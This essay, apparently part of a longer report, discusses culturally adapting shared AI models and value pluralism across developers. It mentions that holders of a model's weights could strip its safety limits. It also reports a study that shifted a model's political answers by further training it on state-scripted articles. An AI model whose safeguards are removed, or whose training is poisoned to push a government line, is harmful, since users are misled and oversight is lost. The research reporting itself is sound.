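Instructions of this kind also produce stereotypes. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When asked to answer as a member of a group, the models gave less varied answers than real members did, and their answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine the group thinks than to what its members said. One likely cause is that people seldom state their own identity when they write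 online, so much of the text that names a group comes from outside it. An instruction about Azerbaijani families could therefore replace a foreign default with outsiders' idea of Azerbaijanis, and either would lead to poor advice for a divorced engineer in Baku whose mother wants to stay in her own flat in Ganja.

Local documents can supply what an instruction cannot, such as the Azerbaijani legal texts that Aliyev said were essential. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context window with it. At the same price, ten thousand tokens of extra text add 2.5 cents to a question, so the main expense is preparing the collection. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports a similar effort for food imports, in which the emirate and OpenAI are converting regulations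 into a form AI systems can read. Each of the AI's assessments links to the regulation behind it, and officials make the final decision.

Giving a model documents improves what it knows about a culture more than how it writes. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave models access to web search and tested them on national customs, artefacts and institutions. Search raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions but also made stereotyped judgements more likely. Human evaluators did not find that the models' writing showed more familiarity with the culture.

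Giving a model instructions or documents does not change its weights, and the developer keeps final authority. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), published in October, ranks every instruction by authority.

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Instructions from API customers.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which the context alone can override.

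A ministry that built a service on OpenAI's API would be a customer. Its instruction about elderly parents would take priority over a user's, but OpenAI could override it with a system message that the ministry might not know about.

### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Fine-tuning trains the model further on sample answers. Adjusting every weight is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Suppose one part of the model uses a table of weights, W, with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

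W + B × A

where B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The correction is a small file that a language community could own, although it does nothing without the model it corrects.

Computing is a minor part of the cost of adapting a model. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens when it began offering GPT-4o fine-tuning in 2024. At that price, three passes through 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each would have cost about $190, while paying Azerbaijani writers $5 for each answer would have cost $25,000. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI also localises ChatGPT through post-training, because retraining a model for each market would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique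 told him that small adjustments can make better use of dialect samples already in the pretraining text.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict how a population will answer survey questions. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), Cao and colleagues gave a model a survey question and the name of a country, then measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They adjusted the model's weights to bring these probabilities close to the shares of people who had chosen each answer. The model's predictions were far better than with prompting alone, even for countries and a survey left out of the training. They were still unreliable, especially on new questions, and predicting a country's opinions is easier than giving good advice to someone who lives there.

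Survey answers also make poor training material on their own. Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found that training on survey answers alone could make a model represent different cultures as more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding written accounts of customs and everyday situations made its representations of the cultures more distinct. A community that wants good results therefore has to write extensively about itself or find others to do so.

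Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training with local text. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 100 billion tokens would therefore take 4.2 × 10^22 operations, or about 29,000 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2.50 an hour, this would cost about $73,000. The cost grows in proportion to the model's size, but the shortage of text is a harder problem for most languages, which do not have 100 billion tokens.

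Much less data can be enough to improve fluency. In *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer* (2024), Kuulmets and colleagues continued the pretraining of a small Llama 2 model on 5 billion tokens, three-quarters of them Estonian. After further training on instructions in Estonian and English, the model did significantly better on Estonian tasks. They tested language and reasoning but not values, which need not improve at the same time. Naous and colleagues' work on Arabic suggests that text in a language may be mostly about life elsewhere.

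MacAskill's treaty would complicate continued pretraining. The example above uses only about 1/24,000 of his training limit, but the shared model would probably exceed the limit before local training began. If the project counted the operations already used to train that model, a community would need approval for any further training, even on a single Azerbaijani novel.

A community that held the weights could train the model as it liked and keep an old version running for as long as it had the chips. It could also remove safety limits, which a single developer would have good reason to resist. In MacAskill's plan, only the founders would hold the weights.

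### Drift back towards pretraining

Local training may not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave in a particular way, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then trained them on examples of the opposite behaviour. The models lost the first behaviour quickly until they were close to how they had behaved after pretraining, and then lost it more slowly. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

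"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares a model trained on two datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives a similar rule for training, in which new data disturbs what a model learned from an earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If a developer pretrained a model on 1,000 times as much text as a community used to adapt it, further training would disturb what the model learned from the community's text about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

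The experiments used fairly small models and did not test customs or family advice. They also do not show that an adapted model changes without further training. The danger for a community comes with updates, because a developer that adds new skills to a locally trained model may unintentionally weaken the local training. A separate LoRA correction avoids this problem, but it will not fit the developer's next model.

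A more ordinary threat is that the developer will replace the model. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models, and customers who had fine-tuned them had to repeat the work on newer ones. A company can treat this as a business expense, but a school system would need to keep its sample answers, collect new ones where the model had changed, and test everything again before term began. A community that keeps its own training material and tests can repeat this work each time a model is replaced, as long as the developer still sells fine-tuning.

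### Three aims for a pluralistic model

Even a community with full control over the later stages of training would have to decide what the model should do when community members disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three possible aims. Each would lead the model to answer differently if an Azerbaijani user wrote, "My mother is 78 and can't manage alone any more. What should I do?"

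An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. The model would describe having her mother move in, sharing the care among siblings, paying for help at home and finding a residential home, along with the reasons people give for each. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Hasanov would still object to the list.

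A steerable model adopts a particular outlook on request and keeps to it. If asked to follow Azerbaijani custom, the model can assume that the user's mother will live with family and go on to discuss the spare room, the stairs and what each sibling should contribute. This comes closest to what Hasanov wants. But if a ministry has fixed the outlook, the user may be unable to change it when her mother would rather stay in her own flat.

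A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population would. Suppose 80% of Azerbaijanis would take the mother in, 15% would pay for help at home and 5% would choose a residential home. Out of every 100 users with this question, the model would advise 80 to take their mothers in and five to look for a residential home. This is useful for predicting a poll but a strange way to give advice, because those five would get a different recommendation for no reason connected with their mothers. The developer would also have to choose which population to match, and the figures for women may differ from those for the whole country if daughters do most of the caring.

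Ordinary post-training seems to work against the third aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the earlier versions tended to match the spread of human answers better. This makes sense because post-training rewards a model for giving the answer raters prefer, while a population holds several opinions.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to pursue all three aims with a shared model. A large model draws on several small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. It can summarise all their comments, follow the one that fits the user, or combine their answers in proportion to each community's share of a population. Feng and colleagues found that the large models' outputs generally reflected what the small ones supplied, and that adding a new community did not require retraining the large model.

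This looks like a technical version of Renner's councils. Each language community could own a small model outright, well under the treaty's training limit, while the costly general abilities would stay in the large shared model. But the shared model still writes the final answer, so its developer's rules apply to everything the small models contribute.

### OpenAI's localisation rules

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules on how far a local version may depart from a global model. In May 2025, it launched OpenAI for Countries, offering governments a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, "in coordination with the US government" (OpenAI, 2025). *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 6 February, set out the limits on this adaptation.

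Some of OpenAI's limits apply to every use of its models, in every country. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable mass violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. Localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires an omission, the answer must include a notice giving the type of information removed and the reason, but not the information itself. The answer must also identify anything added. A user who sees an omission notice knows that something is missing but has to find it elsewhere.

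These promises are less clear when applied to advice. The number of care homes in Baku and the share of elderly people who live with their children are facts, but a recommendation that a mother should move in with her daughter is not a fact. OpenAI could probably let a local version start from that recommendation without breaking its rule, provided the version did not hide other arrangements or misreport their results. Hasanov's complaint is therefore easier to meet under these rules than a demand for a national version of history.

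The promises also have two large exceptions. First, the Model Spec's restrictions on localisation do not apply to legal compliance, so a government whose request for an omission is refused can pass a law requiring it. OpenAI would then make the omission and disclose it. Second, OpenAI encourages API customers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer promises, but does not require them to. A chatbot that a ministry provides for its officials could therefore be exempt from the rule on facts.

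OpenAI defends this freedom partly by pointing to competition. It expects customers who restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market", and it notes that users can always turn to its own consumer products. Both safeguards would be weaker under a monopoly. Local services could still compete with one another, but they would all run on the same model, and a government could license only one of these services.

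The rules do not appear to have changed since February, as OpenAI's page on the country programme still lists them as its latest update. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. It adds that if its models followed only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still makes some moral judgements for other countries, because it chooses the fixed limits and can revise them without a vote by the countries that rely on its models.

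### Estonia's school app

Estonia's AI Leap programme is the best-documented case of adaptation under these rules. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a version of ChatGPT for upper-secondary students that the programme built with OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the programme keeps testing the app against them and adjusting it. The app answers in Estonian except in language lessons, and directs students in distress to Estonian support services.

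Estonia had real influence over this version. Students were originally due to start in September 2025, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). Schools had no legal basis for using such apps in lessons until parliament changed the law that December, so students got access in late January 2026. The programme also insisted that OpenAI not train its models on students' conversations. The pilot year cost €4 million, or €200 for each of the 20,000 eligible students, though this included teacher training.

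By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. It is not yet known whether it improves learning, but a randomised trial is due to report later in 2026. *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), a report in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes the programme's extension to vocational schools this autumn. The programme's director, Ivo Visak, knew of no vocational school that did not want to join.

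These changes mostly concern language and teaching method. They show that a country of 1.4 million people can persuade a developer to change how a model teaches, but not what would happen if it wanted different answers on a moral question. The programme itself treats this as unsettled, and commissioned a risk assessment that the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics carried out from January to June 2026. According to AI Leap's summary, the 12 risks include "value drift", meaning that an app controlled by an outside provider might convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's. Others are harm to the Estonian language and culture, higher prices and service failure. The assessors present these as possibilities to guard against rather than predictions, and also warn that a domestic system might be lower in quality and less secure than a foreign one.

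Estonia can act on such warnings because it has more than one supplier. Shah (2026), in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, reports that Estonia worked with Google as well as OpenAI. It also has its own experts to judge the results, including the psychologists who wrote the tutoring criteria. These experts would be just as useful if there were only one developer, but Estonia could not then switch to another.

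Local control can also disadvantage linguistic minorities. More than a quarter of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their first language, and an app that answers only in Estonian supports the state's policy of moving all schools to Estonian. There is a fair educational reason for this, and Russian-speaking students can use ordinary chatbots at home. But OpenAI adapted the model to the state's view of what Estonian schools should be, a view that some of the students' families dispute.

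### The planned Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

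The intended users were government staff, so the consumer promise about the balance of facts might not have applied. OpenAI's ban on large-scale manipulation would have applied, but it is debatable whether a chatbot that favours the government's line manipulates the officials who use it. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law forbids an answer. Albergotti illustrates how this might work with a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content and is told that the request breaks the law.

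Nine months later there is no public sign that the special version exists. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI at the start of November, but neither Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* nor the state news agency WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) mentions a localised chatbot. WAM quotes OpenAI's regional policy lead on energy, government services, investment and the wider use of AI. The lack of any mention is weak evidence, since a government need not announce a tool for its own staff. One of the agreements, a five-year pact between OpenAI and the G42 company Inception42 on AI in government, business and education, could still lead to such a tool.

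The UAE is also keeping an alternative to OpenAI's models. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that Inception42 and an Abu Dhabi university released Jais 3, a model made for Arabic and its dialects, in October. The company that will help OpenAI expand in the Emirates therefore has its own model to fall back on.

The case also casts doubt on the phrase "local values". Almost nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreign citizens, most of them from South Asia and other Arab countries. A version in Emirati dialect that reflected the monarchy's politics would represent the state, and perhaps many of its citizens, but not most of the people who live there.

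### For and against fixed limits

A rule that no government can change protects people from their own government. If local versions must keep the balance of facts, Azerbaijan cannot order one that says only that the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh "left" in 2023, and Armenia cannot order one that omits the hundreds of thousands of Azerbaijanis whom the war of the early 1990s drove from their homes. Dissenters gain most, because a government's demand for a friendlier account is usually what Kymlicka calls an internal restriction. Minorities also gain, since a national majority may be content with a model that treats minorities as foreigners.

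The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), when several Asian leaders were dismissing political freedoms as Western. He pointed to Asian defences of tolerance, such as the edicts of the Indian emperor Ashoka in the third century BC, and denied that governments were the only interpreters of their countries' cultures. Many local people may support a fixed limit that their ruler calls foreign, but be unable to say so in public.

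The opposing argument is just as old. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association's executive board warned that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN was then drafting, might merely express the values of Western Europe and America. The association later changed its position, but the warning applies quite well to a company's rules. OpenAI forbids uses of its models that undermine "human autonomy", but people disagree about what autonomy requires. A woman who lets her parents choose her husband may be exercising it or giving it up. A developer that applies the rule has to take a view, and engineers in San Francisco may do so without noticing.

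"Balance" causes a similar problem. To judge whether an account of a war is balanced, a developer needs to know which sources are credible and which events matter most. It will probably rely on the sources best represented in its training text, which are largely in English. It might then discount an Azerbaijani historian's account of Karabakh, even if she is right, because her work is not online or has never been translated.

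This criticism applies less to some limits than to others. Charles Taylor argued in "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999) that peoples can agree on norms while keeping different reasons for them. One person may condemn torture because individuals have dignity, while a Buddhist may condemn it because people should harm no living thing. OpenAI's bans on help with genocide, torture and human trafficking are norms of this kind, and most states have signed treaties against all three. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts is also worth having, but it needs more interpretation, so it matters more who interprets it.

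The European Court of Human Rights has had to combine fixed limits with local latitude for decades. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it let Britain punish the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a frank chapter on sex, even though the book was on sale in several other countries. The court found no uniform European idea of morals, so it left the state a "margin of appreciation". In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), it allowed much less latitude for Northern Ireland's law against sex between men, because the law concerned a most private part of life and most member states had abandoned such laws.

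The procedure has advantages even if one disagrees with either judgment, and no AI developer offers anything comparable. The individuals affected brought the cases themselves, the court gave reasons, and every member state, now including Azerbaijan, has a judge on it. The margin gives local customs some weight without letting governments decide by themselves which customs count, though critics say it makes rights depend on majority opinion.

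### What adaptation would need

A shared model would answer the cultural objection only if access to it were guaranteed. At present a developer can withdraw its service quickly. In June 2024, OpenAI gave API users in China about two weeks' notice that it would block them from 9 July. Under MacAskill's draft, a country that broke the training limit would lose access as part of the penalty, so its primary schools could lose a language programme over a dispute about data centres. A treaty could protect access by listing the few grounds for cutting off a school or a hospital, having an independent tribunal hear the dispute before any cutoff, and requiring the developer to keep an old version running until communities had adapted the new one.

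Local control would mean that a community owned its documents, sample answers, tests and corrections to the weights. The community would also need the right to fine-tune the model and continue its pretraining on the developer's secure machines, so that the weights never left them. The developer could check the results for danger but could not judge them on taste. It would have to show the community any system message that overrode a local instruction, which OpenAI does not currently promise its customers. An elected council could hold these rights on a community's behalf, so that Talysh speakers in Azerbaijan, for example, would not have to go through the government in Baku.

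A say over the limits is the hardest of these to grant. The founders in MacAskill's plan can set the constraints on the model constitution without anyone else's vote. But a body in which every people had an equal voice might weaken the safety rules, which the project exists to keep strict, along with the cultural ones. The treaty could leave rules about catastrophic harm to the project and give rules about values and the presentation of facts to a wider body. A court could hear complaints from individuals as well as governments. Many disputes would then be about whether the project or the wider body should control a particular rule. A model's refusal to discuss a separatist movement, for example, could be a precaution against violence or a favour to the government that the movement opposes.

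## Whether plural values require plural developers

Even with a court and a wider vote over the rules, one institution would still decide how every frontier model ranks conflicting values. Some objectors think no single institution should do this, however fairly it is run, because there is no one correct ranking to train a model on. They conclude that the world needs several development centres. The claim about values has a long history in philosophy, but the conclusion about developers requires several further premises.

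### Value pluralism in Berlin and Raz

Value pluralism is the thesis that there are many real values which conflict and cannot be reduced to one scale. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did most to popularise it, attacked the belief that all good things must ultimately fit together. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he argued that people have good reason to want liberty, equality, justice and mercy, but that more of one can mean less of another. A judge may be right to show mercy, but the victim still gets less justice. Berlin later made a similar point about whole ways of life in an essay on Machiavelli. The ambition and civic pride that Machiavelli admired in ancient Rome conflict with Christian humility, and nobody can have both in full.

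The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more exact test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman in Baku can take a job abroad or stay to look after her mother, and thinks neither choice is better. If the two were equal, another $50 a month in salary would make the job the better choice. But she may well feel that the job is still no better with the extra money. If she is right, the options were never equal, and they can't be ranked on a common scale.

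Berlin distinguished pluralism from relativism, which he compared in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988) to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, with nothing more to discuss. He thought values were objective, and that people could understand why a distant culture lived by a value they ranked lower. He also thought some practices were simply wrong. A pluralist can therefore say that something of real worth is lost when one ranking displaces all the others, not only that some people dislike the change, which is all a relativist can say.

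Value pluralism is also different from disagreement. People can disagree about a question that has one right answer, such as whether a vaccine works, and the woman in Baku faces a conflict of values even if everyone she knows shares her doubts. Surveys measure disagreement, so if one finds that Chinese and American respondents differ over divorce, both groups may be responding to something valuable, or one may be mistaken.

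### The missing premises

Berlin's and Raz's writings do not settle how many organisations should train AI models. Berlin believed in both pluralism and liberalism, but he told an interviewer that they were not logically connected, so he did not think pluralism settled even that larger political question. A pluralist could accept a single developer whose model explained each conflict of values honestly, much as one library can hold both Machiavelli and the Sermon on the Mount. The objector needs five more premises to show that there should be several developers.

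1. A model often has to put one value ahead of another, at least by default.
2. If the same ranking became the default everywhere, people would lose something valuable.
3. A single developer could not reliably offer several rankings.
4. Separate developers would offer different rankings.
5. The gain would be worth its cost, including any added risk of catastrophe.

The difficulty of building a neutral model supports premise 1. Raz gives some support to premise 2 by arguing, much as Kymlicka does, that people's options depend on shared practices, since nobody can marry in a society without marriage. If a shared model made it harder to keep up the custom of caring for parents at home, some Azerbaijanis would lose an option they could not recreate alone. But Raz's argument concerns the range of options and does not address who supplies them. Researchers have begun to test premise 4 by comparing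 models from different countries.

### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

Comparing Chinese and American models is the best available test, because companies in the two countries train their models under different laws and for different home markets. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from each country with thousands of people from both. The American models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and the Chinese ones included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

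The researchers used two questionnaires. The first has 36 statements about six moral concerns, including care, loyalty, authority and purity, and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable actions such as divorce, corporal punishment and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each model each question 20 times and averaged the answers.

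They then treated each set of answers as an arrow, with one dimension per question, and measured the angle between a model's arrow and each person's. An invented example with three questions shows how this works. The figures in brackets are the answers minus each respondent's own average, so that someone lenient about everything doesn't look different from someone strict about everything.

| Action | American | Chinese | Model |
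|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 (+3) | 4 (−2) | 7 (+3) |
| Death penalty | 5 (0) | 9 (+3) | 2 (−2) |
| Parents beating children | 2 (−3) | 5 (−1) | 3 (−1) |

The measure, called cosine similarity, multiplies the bracketed figures question by question, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared figures. For the model and the American, this gives

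(3 × 3 + (−2) × 0 + (−1) × (−3)) ÷ (√14 × √18) = 12 ÷ 15.9 = 0.76

The score for the model and the Chinese respondent is −11 ÷ 14, or −0.79. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. This model ranks the three actions much as the American does, and in almost the reverse of the Chinese respondent's order.

The models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, Haslett and colleagues found no evidence that a model's country of origin affected this tilt. Five models refused some World Values Survey questions every time, which left 15 models for that comparison. On average, their similarity score was 0.30 higher with American respondents than with Chinese ones. Origin changed this gap by only 0.03, implying gaps of about 0.315 for the American models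 and 0.285 for the Chinese ones.

Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese did little to close the gap. On the World Values Survey, asking in a language that matched the respondents' nationality raised similarity by 0.04, and so did giving the model a matching persona.

Statements about care contributed most to the tilt on the moral questionnaire. The models and the Americans rated them very highly, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. On the survey, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

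The study's strengths for this purpose are its 20 models, repeated questions and large human samples, but it has limits beyond the usual doubts about giving surveys to models. It compared the models with people from only two countries, so a model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people might be closer still to Swedes. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answer was slightly more like individual Americans' answers than like individual Chinese people's, presumably because the Chinese respondents varied more among themselves. The models' tilt toward Americans was much larger, so this explains only part of it. The survey questions also left out political regimes and security, because Chinese respondents had no answers on record for some of those items. This omission matters because Chinese law constrains developers most on politics.

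### Where developers do differ

Models from different developers describe political figures differently. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

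This comparison changes both the language and the developer, but differences between regions remained when Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages. The models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, differed most from the rest, in the direction Buyl and colleagues label conservative nationalism. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and environmentalism, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

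The method is close to ordinary use because nobody asked the models for their opinions. Its weakness is that each model scored its own responses, so differences in scores could partly be differences in how the models score. Buyl and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the differences, but they argue that regulators should try to prevent monopolies to preserve the diversity they found.

The evidence that models have opposed national characters is much weaker. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 with a Chinese model on 200 questions written for the study. In one, an engineer called Meiling must choose between a project that could make her career and helping a struggling team. GPT-4 recommended putting the project first, and the Chinese model recommended helping the team. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to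 +2 (individualist), GPT-4 averaged 1.21 and the Chinese model −0.89.

Fenech-Borg and colleagues compared only one model from each country, so any difference they found could be between the two companies rather than the two countries. They also asked each question only once, at a setting that makes answers vary. Their results refer to Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but the description of their method names the Chinese model only by example, as ERNIE Bot or a model from Alibaba. The study deserves little weight against one that tested 20 models.

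Work on censorship is stronger. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or generally more cautious. Refusal rates differed less between Chinese and English than between Chinese and foreign developers. The study cannot prove that regulation was the cause, and seven of its nine models date from 2023.

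A newer experiment holds the model constant and changes the country in the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. The models also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and pro-government. Overall differences between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included, so the comparison within each model is more reliable. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, seem to behave similarly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for both when questions about political figures were in Russian.

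These findings are compatible with Haslett and colleagues' results. The censorship studies concern politics, whereas Haslett and colleagues asked mostly about personal morality. They also dropped models that would not answer, while Pan and Xu included refusals in their results. Finally, two models can both be nearer to Americans than to Chinese people and still differ from each other, as models at 1 and 3 would on a scale with Americans at 0 and Chinese people at 10.

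Separate developers therefore produce some different outlooks, but a value pluralist should be careful about which differences to welcome. Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That is a falsehood, not another culture's ranking of real values. The contrast between Gemini and Grok is closer to what a pluralist wants, but both models come from companies in California.

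### Why models from different developers converge

Developers train on much the same text. Most of them draw on the public web, where English is heavily over-represented, and a Chinese company that needs trillions of words will use a lot of it too. This shared text includes state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training collection with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. Over 3 million documents, 1.64% of the collection's Chinese part, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia.

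Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of an American model, Llama 2, on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. American companies' commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. Some of the political language in a model developed in California can therefore come from the Chinese government.

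Developers may also train their models on answers from another company's stronger model. This practice, called distillation, lowers the cost of training, and the new model may pick up the original's values along with its skills. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek did this, but they can only guess how much distillation matters because companies keep their training data secret.

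Common post-training methods may have a similar effect. Many developers train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model trained hard to avoid harm will tend to agree with statements about care. Haslett and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the American tilt on the moral questionnaire. People disagree about whether smacking a child counts as harm, but the method looks neutral to engineers because few people favour harm.

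The similarity extends beyond moral questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues studied some 26,000 real queries that had no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two main groups. Most were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller number described time as a weaver. Across their tests, different companies' models sometimes produced nearly the same wording. The similarity scores can be sensitive to the length of a text, as Liu and Shu showed for other studies, but length does not explain why so many models produced the river metaphor.

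Post-training can also make different developers' models diverge. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They tested small models from seven families, comparing a version of each with pretraining only to one that also had post-training. Six of the seven pretrained-only versions were close to neutral between countries. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted towards their developer's own country or bloc.

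The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from nearly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. An instruction to be neutral reduced this preference but did not remove it. With only seven families, however, at least six would shift in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent accept that their test may have missed preferences already present in the pretrained models. Still, the Qwen result suggests that a developer can change a model's preferences substantially after pretraining, whether or not it means to. Chinese companies have changed their models' treatment of China more than their treatment of divorce, perhaps because their government checks only how models treat China.

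Premise 4 therefore needs another condition. Separate developers will offer different rankings of values if they also choose different training text, raters and rules. A national developer that distilled an American model and copied its training recipe would be legally separate, but its model would give much the same advice.

### Whether one developer could host several outlooks

The same evidence weakens premise 3. If post-training can give a model a marked preference, a single developer could pretrain one model and post-train it in several ways, which would cost far less than pretraining several models. Elected councils like Renner's could take charge of the different versions.

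Dutch broadcasting worked somewhat like this. In 1930 the government divided radio airtime among Catholic, Protestant, socialist and politically neutral associations. The associations shared transmitters, but each had its own members and staff and made its own programmes, so listeners got real variety from a single system. A law that took effect in 1969 tied airtime to membership and allowed new associations to join.

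The arrangement depended on two conditions that a single AI developer might not meet. The associations were independent bodies with a legal right to airtime, so the transmitter company could not replace a Catholic programme it disliked. The transmitters also carried each programme unchanged, whereas a shared base model affects the content of every answer. Versions built on the same base could have the same blind spots and use the same river image, even if their rules about marriage differed.

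A developer could reduce that problem by pretraining two or three base models on different mixtures of text and giving each version a separate team, a guaranteed budget and a governing body that headquarters could not dismiss. These teams would be development centres in most respects except ownership. Premise 3 is probably false as a claim about technical ability, but it is more plausible as a claim about reliability, because a developer without rivals could cut the budget or withdraw a version that its largest member disliked.

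### Reasons for several centres even if their models agree

Several arguments for having more than one developer would hold even if every model gave the same advice about elderly parents. The simplest is that users could switch. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described leaving and complaining as two ways to respond to a declining organisation. If there were only one developer, users could complain but would have no other developer to switch to. A rival with identical values would not help someone who objected to those values, but it would help a school system that the first developer had cut off.

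Hirschman also saw a drawback to leaving. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. If rich countries with strong opinions left a shared model for their own, the remaining countries might find it harder to get the shared model improved.

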